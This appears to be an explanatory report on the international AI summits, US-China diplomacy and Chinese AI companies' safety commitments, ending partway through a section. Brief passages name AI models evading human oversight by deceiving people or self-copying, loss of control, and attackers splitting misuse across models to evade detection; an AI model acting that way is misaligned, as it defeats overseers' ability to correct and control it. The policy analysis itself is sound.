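# International AI summits, US-China diplomacy and the participation of Chinese AI companies

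## What the AI summits are and how China and the United States take part

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. Four have taken place, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. China and the United States, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, have taken part since the start, though sometimes with little enthusiasm.

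The summits initially focused on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, and this breadth worried governments in 2023. A model that helps a chemist or a programmer might also help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's computers, and some researchers feared that developers would lose control of the models. A government acting alone can do little about a model built abroad. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) gave the example of a skilled attacker who could spread requests across American and Chinese models, exploiting differences between the companies' safety policies so that none of them detects the misuse. A country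 may also be slow to restrain its own developers if it expects a rival's to continue unrestrained.

| Date | Name | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Paris | France, with India as co-chair |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi | India |
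| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Geneva | Switzerland |

The United Arab Emirates will take over in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

### How a summit works

The summit series has no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, so much depends on the host, who chooses the theme, draws up the guest list and decides who can attend each session. The theme has shifted from "safety" in 2023 to "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026, as the summit names in the table show.

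Switzerland's preparations for the 2027 summit are an example of this routine. In January 2026, the Swiss cabinet confirmed that it wanted to host the summit, after working closely with India, the previous host, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The final decision came at the New Delhi meeting. The cabinet has since appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, as its delegate for the summit. It has also set two priorities, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results.

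The main product of a summit is usually a *declaration*, a text that governments endorse. No declaration in this series has been legally binding. Officials negotiate the wording in the weeks beforehand, so the ministers and leaders who attend mostly approve an existing text. Because a government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, drafters tend to choose phrases that nobody objects to.

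Governments sign the declaration, while companies make *voluntary commitments*, which are public promises that no court or regulator enforces. A company typically promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, or to publish its rules for doing so. Declarations and commitments often come out at the same place on the same day, and news reports tend to confuse them. But a government that signs a declaration does not bind its country's companies, and a company can make a promise that its government has never endorsed.

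Much of the summits' business is separate from both texts. The New Delhi summit drew delegations from more than 100 countries and included a leaders' session, a round table for chief executives, a research symposium and a trade fair with over 300 exhibitors. In the days around such sessions, ministers hold bilateral meetings, companies announce investments, and the directors of state testing bodies compare methods, but very little of this leaves a public record.

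Diplomats use *track two* to mean unofficial talks, in which scientists, former officials and other people without authority to commit a government explore possible agreements. When serving officials join in a private capacity, the talks are sometimes called "track 1.5". One example of track two is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western computer scientists together since October 2023. Participants can say things that a minister cannot, because nothing they say binds anyone. For the same reason, a strong joint statement from such a meeting is evidence of what experts on both sides believe, but only weak evidence of what Beijing or Washington will do.

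The summit series also has competitors. China holds its own yearly conference in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold direct talks, called the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

### The companies on each side

The most important American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Elon Musk's AI business, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, also builds frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry depends on.

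China's developers include several large technology groups. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, also build models. Huawei does too, but its chips are more important than its models. According to Chan's figures, Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also a large AI developer in China, where its chatbot Doubao earns more than its rivals.

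However, most of the companies that have surprised foreign observers are start-ups. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, unsettled stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that did well against American rivals at lower cost. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes Kimi. MiniMax is a Shanghai company known for video as well as text. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. It has since moved away from training very large models, but is included here because its name appears in the early diplomacy.

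These are small firms by American standards. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. The big Chinese groups also have less capital than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, Chan told the committee, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese developers are short of computing power both because they have less capital and because American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China.

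The two groups also differ in how they release their models. Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone with the hardware can download, run and change. Most of the best American models are closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet and cannot download them. However, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have each released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed.

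The distinction between closed and open-weight models matters a lot for diplomacy. The developer of a closed model can promise to watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that has released the weights can't keep those promises, because other people have copies on their own machines and can remove the safeguards. In practice, the biggest models are hard to run independently. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 total about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a recommended setup of 64 or more specialised chips. A government or a well-funded company could afford that, but a hobbyist could not.

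Like OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks. But Chinese policymakers, according to Chan, care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. If Chan is right, a summit devoted to the dangers of the most advanced models addresses a concern that is less central in Beijing than in London or San Francisco.

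### How far apart they are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models' general ability, has come from the United States. In data to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones varied in 2026. In April, CAISI judged that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted that estimate with the release of Kimi K3 in July, which entered the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index in third place worldwide. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. CAISI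 also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

Two measurements from October appear to contradict each other. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, in The Straits Times, reports that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the American lead at a record low of 3%. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, in which the American lead over the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, had grown from 3 points to 12.

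Most of the conflict comes from the tests. The 3% is the distance between 81.1 and 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench, where the leaders are already bunched near the top and have little room to pull apart. It does not translate into months. The new index of Artificial Analysis takes 60% of its weight from private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily prepare for, and it adds long scientific tasks on which the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 34% against 63% for the leader. So some of the jump from 3 points to 12 reflects a harder ruler and not a bad autumn for Chinese developers. (Kimi K3.1 Pro did come first on one of the nine tests, which covers work at a computer's command line.)

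But the American lead has grown since then. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a gap of up to nine months, but its support is rather thin. The only measurement it cites for the autumn's models, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity alone. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate for the end of 2026, though one strong Chinese release could change it.

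The size of the lead matters politically. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can cite a lead of any size as a reason to keep racing, either because China is close behind or because a large lead might shrink.

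### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, have required a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any public service in mainland China that could sway public opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and developers prepare for the assessment by testing their models on large banks of questions, many of them politically sensitive. The measures do not cover research that does not lead to a public service in China. They therefore regulate what a model says to Chinese users much more than whether it could help build a weapon, the sort of danger the first summit was called to discuss.

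A Chinese developer that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason not to embarrass the government abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Huawei and Zhipu are also both on a US trade blacklist, so a host government that invites them has to consider how its American guests will react.

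American executives have more freedom in this respect. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei both went to New Delhi, and each could speak for his own company regardless of what the US delegation said. When a Chinese company is missing from a summit, outsiders can seldom tell whether the host didn't invite it, the company saw nothing to gain, or someone in Beijing advised against the trip.

### Four questions to ask of each meeting

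Readers can learn more about a summit from who came and at what rank, whom the host left out, who signed what, and what changed afterwards than from the speeches and group photograph that press coverage tends to dwell on.

A delegate's rank limits what they can do. A president or prime minister can agree to something new on the spot, while a vice-minister usually has instructions and must consult their government about anything those don't cover. Governments also use rank as a signal, sending someone junior when they want to be present without seeming keen. The guest list for each session matters too, because a delegation may attend the opening but not be invited to the meeting where officials discuss security.

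The meaning of a signature depends on the exact document. A country gives up very little by endorsing a general declaration, so a refusal to sign is often more informative than a signature. For companies, it matters whether the promise names something an outsider could later look for, such as a published document with a date.

The effects of a summit are the hardest to establish, because governments and companies tend to save announcements for it. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models, on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, but had announced it the week before. The summit may have sped up the decision to create the institute, or it may only have been an occasion to launch it.

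## Bletchley Park, 2023: China and the United States sign the same declaration

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had called the summit and spent part of that autumn defending his decision to invite China.

### The dispute over inviting China

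Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, during a visit to the United States. British officials initially described it as a meeting of "like-minded countries", a phrase that would normally exclude China, according to Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023). By August they were keen for China to attend, but Japan objected. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a report by Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, that Tokyo had told London it would not support an invitation. The Japanese government thought it was too early to bring China into top-level talks because the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had not yet agreed on its own position. Nikkei also mentioned a proposal for a separate AI summit for G7 leaders.

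James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. HuffPost UK predicted a furious backlash from Conservative MPs. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, had already said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak".

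In late October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, called on him to cancel China's invitation. She argued that Beijing uses AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit, as Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She thought the concerns behind the government's decision to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G network should also have kept China off the guest list. But some Conservatives who wanted a tougher policy on China supported Sunak. Bob Seely, a member of the foreign affairs committee, called the invitation broadly good news, but warned that China might see what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

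Ministers gave much the same answer each time. In a written reply of 17 October, which the UK Parliament published as *China* (2023), they argued that they could not protect the British public from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. They had in mind risks that cross borders, including misuse that leads to biological attacks or cyberattacks. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told City A.M. that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of making AI safe and another for the rest of the world (*UK minister*). None of this addressed Truss's point that China might not keep its word, although the declaration ultimately contained few commitments that China could break.

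Beijing, meanwhile, complained that Britain had offered it only a partial role. In September the state-owned China Daily objected to a plan for China to attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, and blamed American pressure. It urged Sunak to show backbone and treat China as a full participant. A week before the summit, Sunak conceded that he could not be completely certain China would attend.

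### Who came

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, so its senior delegate far outranked China's.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names the organisations confirmed to attend, but not the individuals. The list includes two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It also includes more than 15 American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and xAI, along with American universities and research institutes such as Stanford, Berkeley and RAND.

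Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are not on the list, even though Baidu's Ernie Bot was the Chinese product that journalists most often compared with ChatGPT. DeepSeek was only a few months old and almost unknown abroad. The two Chinese companies that attended were big and established, and the start-ups that later worried American officials did not take part in the first summit.

Wu and Raimondo shared the stage at the opening session. Raimondo called for global solutions even as nations compete, and Wu called for cooperation against the unintended harms of frontier models, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Wu also defended two Chinese interests in the speech. Wu defended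 the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the second remark as a reference to American export controls, which the Commerce Department had tightened on 17 October.

According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched the day after those new controls, and asked for developing countries to have a larger say in how the world governs AI.

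### What the declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the risks of AI already in use, such as bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content. It then identifies two main sources of danger from frontier AI. People might deliberately misuse a model, or developers might lose control of one because its behaviour doesn't match what they intended. The declaration says this is partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm,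 either deliberate or unintentional".

In response, the signatories plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each government will develop its own policies to deal with them, which may include safety tests and more openness from companies. They accept that these policies may differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They say developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The only commitment with a date is to meet again in 2024.

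The declaration sets no limit on what anyone may build and no capability level at which a developer must stop. It contains no inspections or penalties, and no deadlines for new policies. It also omits military AI, export controls and the open release of models, the subjects on which China and the United States were most likely to disagree.

Delegates did discuss stronger measures. The British record of the meeting, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), lists several that they put off to later summits:

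- turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law
- in some circumstances, presuming that a model is dangerous until someone proves it safe
- having governments test models early in training, well before release
- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

The summary doesn't attribute these ideas to particular delegations, so it doesn't show whether the Chinese or the Americans supported any of them.

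Some of the wording suited Beijing. The signatories welcome efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap, which is similar to what Wu's delegation asked for. However, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also endorsed the text and had their own reasons to want this wording, so it is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

### The second day

On 2 November Sunak chaired a smaller meeting, which produced an agreement on testing AI models. The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, plus ten companies. Eight of the companies were American. The other two were Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google, and the French start-up Mistral.

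Sunak presented this as a major change. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that until then only the companies had tested their models, and that governments and companies would now work together on tests before release. The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. Governments "plan" to invest in their own ability to test, depending on their circumstances, and to share results with other countries where they can do so safely. They accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models built on their territory, before and after release. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that none of this was binding.

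Even so, it was more concrete than the declaration, because it concerned particular companies and their next models. Britain's new AI Safety Institute was also ready to do the work, and its first task was to prepare tests in time for the models due in 2024.

China was not part of the agreement, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph that day. Britain declined to explain why. The Chinese science ministry then said that Wu had attended a meeting on the second day, and referred further questions to the British. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) listed three explanations then circulating: Britain had kept China out of sessions meant for like-minded countries, China did not support the testing agreement, or Wu was too junior to stand beside a US vice president and the president of the European Commission.

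Most of the evidence suggests that Britain decided to leave China out of the second day. A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would not be invited to it. On 1 November Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The list of participants is also consistent with this. It consists of the G7 countries, the European Union and three other close partners of the United States, and it omits 18 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the declaration, including India, Brazil, Israel and the Netherlands. Britain seems to have chosen a small group of friendly countries, which left out many others besides China.

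A Chinese refusal is harder to establish, because no public evidence shows that Britain made China an offer. Reuters wrote that China "did not agree to the proposal" and that the ministry would not say why, which could mean that Beijing turned one down. If Britain did make an offer, Beijing had reasons to decline, since the text refers to cooperation among governments "with aligned interests" and to tests of national security risks. Protocol, which might explain the photograph, doesn't explain why China didn't join the agreement, since a vice-minister with instructions from Beijing could have endorsed it, as Wu had endorsed the declaration the day before.

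It remains unclear which meeting Wu attended. Reuters called it a ministerial meeting, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* placed Wu in the closed meetings of government leaders. Britain had planned separate talks that day for Sunak's small group and for ministers under Michelle Donelan, the science secretary. The digital ministers at the summit committed to a joint scientific report, which China backed. Wu therefore probably sat with Donelan's ministers rather than Sunak's group, though neither government has confirmed this.

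### The International AI Safety Report

That scientific report has outlasted everything else agreed at Bletchley Park. Sunak had proposed it the week before, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the model. The report follows that model only in part, because independent scientists control its text, whereas governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line.

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, and promised to supply the secretariat. According to the chair's statement, *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), the report would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. An advisory panel would include representatives of the countries at the summit. The narrow remit made the report easier for rivals to support, because a government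 could nominate an expert without accepting any conclusion about what it should do.

An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated members of the full edition's advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official. Two other prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, served as senior advisers, as did Americans such as Dawn Song of Berkeley and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

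The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the European Union, but the United States declined to, TIME reported. On the report, at least, China stayed involved while the United States withdrew, although Truss had predicted that China would not honour what it agreed at Bletchley Park. Nominating an expert is a small commitment, however, and American scientists continued to work on the report without their government's support.

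### Whether the signatures meant anything

Opinions at the time varied widely. Cuéllar (2023), the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought British officials had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough". A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute granted that Wu and Raimondo appearing on one stage was a good sign, but argued that the apparent success did not hold up under scrutiny. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, called the declaration a symbolic first step with few tangible actions, but considered it notable that both powers had signed.

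The sceptics are right that the text did not require Beijing or Washington to change a law, delay a model or reveal anything. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave Henshall a more hopeful comparison, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated while remaining enemies. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on a shared danger, but it also created binding duties and inspections to check them, and Bletchley Park produced neither. The number of countries involved fell from 28 to 10 when the subject moved from describing risks to testing products.

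The declaration did take some political effort, though. Sunak accepted a fight within his own party and overrode a G7 ally to bring China to the summit. China sent a delegation on terms that its state press had called ludicrous, which suggests that attending had some value to Beijing. The wording was also stronger than it might have been. Two weeks before the summit, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Britain wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Such phrases often disappear in negotiation, but this one remained almost intact in the final text, which China endorsed.

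China's motives are harder to judge. In the week before the summit, Yao and several other Chinese academics had signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared it, which might mean that Beijing shared the concern. He also suggested that joining safety talks could give China time to develop its own AI. He told Henshall that American diplomats often complain that China treats shared problems such as climate change and space debris as bargaining chips in its wider rivalry with the United States.

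Drexel blamed much of the difficulty on Washington, which he said had "declared something close to economic war on China" with its chip controls. He thought those controls might still push Beijing towards cooperation. If Chinese leaders came to believe they could not keep pace, they would have more reason to support strict international rules, because the rules would slow the Americans too.

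## Seoul, 2024: Chinese companies and voluntary safety commitments

China's government attended the AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024 but signed none of its texts. The Chinese company Zhipu joined 15 other developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises to test models for severe risks, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and publish a document explaining this by the next summit. Two more Chinese companies joined in February 2025, just before the deadline, but none of the three published the document in time.

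### China at the ministers' meeting

South Korea and Britain planned the Seoul meeting as a "mini summit", held partly online. They reused the guest list from Bletchley Park and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, and Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video on 21 May. Digital ministers met in Seoul the next day.

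Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which Australia's Department of Industry republished along with the summit's other texts. The same governments had joined Sunak's small meeting on the second day at Bletchley Park. In an annex, they stated their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety, with their AI safety institutes at its centre. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes by then, and CSIS counted this growth among the summit's achievements. China had no part in the plan, but the hosts hadn't invited it to the leaders' session, so its absence from the texts doesn't show what Beijing wanted.

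Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the EU signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. It is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what would make a model dangerous. Ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

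China took part in person. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its delegation included officials, academics and companies and joined the discussion of AI safety. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. All of them except China adopted the statement.

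China's absence from the ministerial statement looks deliberate, though it isn't clear whether Beijing refused to sign or the hosts never asked. The British account says only that London looked forward to continued engagement with China. Parts of the text may have deterred Beijing. Ministers accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models built in their countries, and planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes, which China did not yet have. The statement also mentions human rights twice, but this is a weaker explanation because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it. China had agreed six months earlier that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it did not join this first attempt to define where that danger begins.

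### What the companies promised

The 16 companies made their promises separately, on the first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Zhipu of China, Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government called the agreement a world first and emphasized that it included a Chinese company.

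AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the opening paragraph, each company promises to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025. This is the promise that outsiders can most easily check. Eight clauses then set out how each company should manage severe risks.

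Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, how people might use or misuse it, and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider outside tests, including any by its own government.

Under Clause II, the company sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples. It then monitors how close its models are to them. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which rules out very vague ones.

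Under Clause III, the company commits to explain how it will keep risks below its thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. If a model reaches a threshold anyway, Clause IV allows the company to continue only if it judges that its safeguards bring the risk back below that threshold. If no safeguard can do that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

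Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its next model can do this. The company adds filters that block such requests and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work, but if testers keep getting past them, clause IV rules out a release and perhaps further development. An open-weight developer like Zhipu can't rely on filters that other people can remove, so keeping to clause IV might mean not publishing such a model's weights.

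The remaining clauses are less demanding. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to give named roles and sufficient resources to the work (VI). They will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). They will also explain how outsiders such as academics and governments help assess their models (VIII). Separately, they endorse a list of existing good practices, including *red-teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

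Two of the definitions matter for China. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by several months, so a Chinese developer could argue that none of its models are covered, though there is no sign that Zhipu has done so. Companies that withhold details from the public should still share them with trusted bodies such as their "home government", defined as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Zhipu would therefore report to Beijing and OpenAI to Washington, which would not tell either government about the other's companies.

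The text makes no one responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so a careless developer could comply by setting them very high.

### Three Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at Seoul. Tencent sent someone to the ministers' sessions, according to the Japanese list, but did not sign. Singer (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand. Singer thought the companies' absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. It is unclear why Zhipu signed when larger Chinese companies did not, but a start-up that wanted foreign customers had something to gain from appearing beside OpenAI and Google.

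MiniMax and 01.AI were the second and third Chinese signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Officials added them to the list on the UK government's website on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. In the change log, they said only that they had added organisations, without naming any. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, noticed the change the same day and reported a significant increase in Chinese companies.

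Four companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to 20, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. The other two were American companies, Nvidia and the coding-model start-up Magic. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Moonshot have not signed. The three Chinese signatories are two active developers of large models and 01.AI, which has moved away from training them.

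### Who published a safety framework

METR also tracks which signatories have published a framework. The table uses METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as it stood in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a framework for severe risks | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
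| China | 3 | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Elsewhere | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing rules but did not set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on its devices.

The American companies' record was less impressive at the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories in February 2025 and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise. An earlier version of METR's tracker listed xAI's framework as a draft and Nvidia's as missing. Both companies later published frameworks. Both versions of the tracker list the three Chinese companies' frameworks as missing.

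More recent evidence on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It asked signatories in a questionnaire how far they had got with their frameworks, and Z.ai chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Mistral has none either, so the failing is not unique to Chinese companies. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, for which METR's list remains the best evidence.

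A published safety framework can still be weak. The seven outside experts who graded the companies included Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist whom Beijing had nominated to advise on the International AI Safety Report. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic the highest mark, a B-minus. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, each got a D-minus. The reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because nobody in the company has defined authority to act on them. They also found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers.

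More seriously, American companies have been reducing the obligations in their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger limit. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Axios also reported this trend in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

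Clause IV makes no exception for competition, so a company that has promised not to release a model it can't make safe is supposed to hold back even if a rival releases one. The commitments do allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a revised framework isn't automatically a breach. But making restraint depend on competitors removes much of what clause IV was meant to secure. It also makes a Chinese company's lack of published limits more important, because an American competitor can then more easily justify having none. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support the option of a pause, but only if other leading developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time and could prove it.

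### The Chinese industry's own pledge

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate document, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (AGORA, 2024). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the commitments, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced them.

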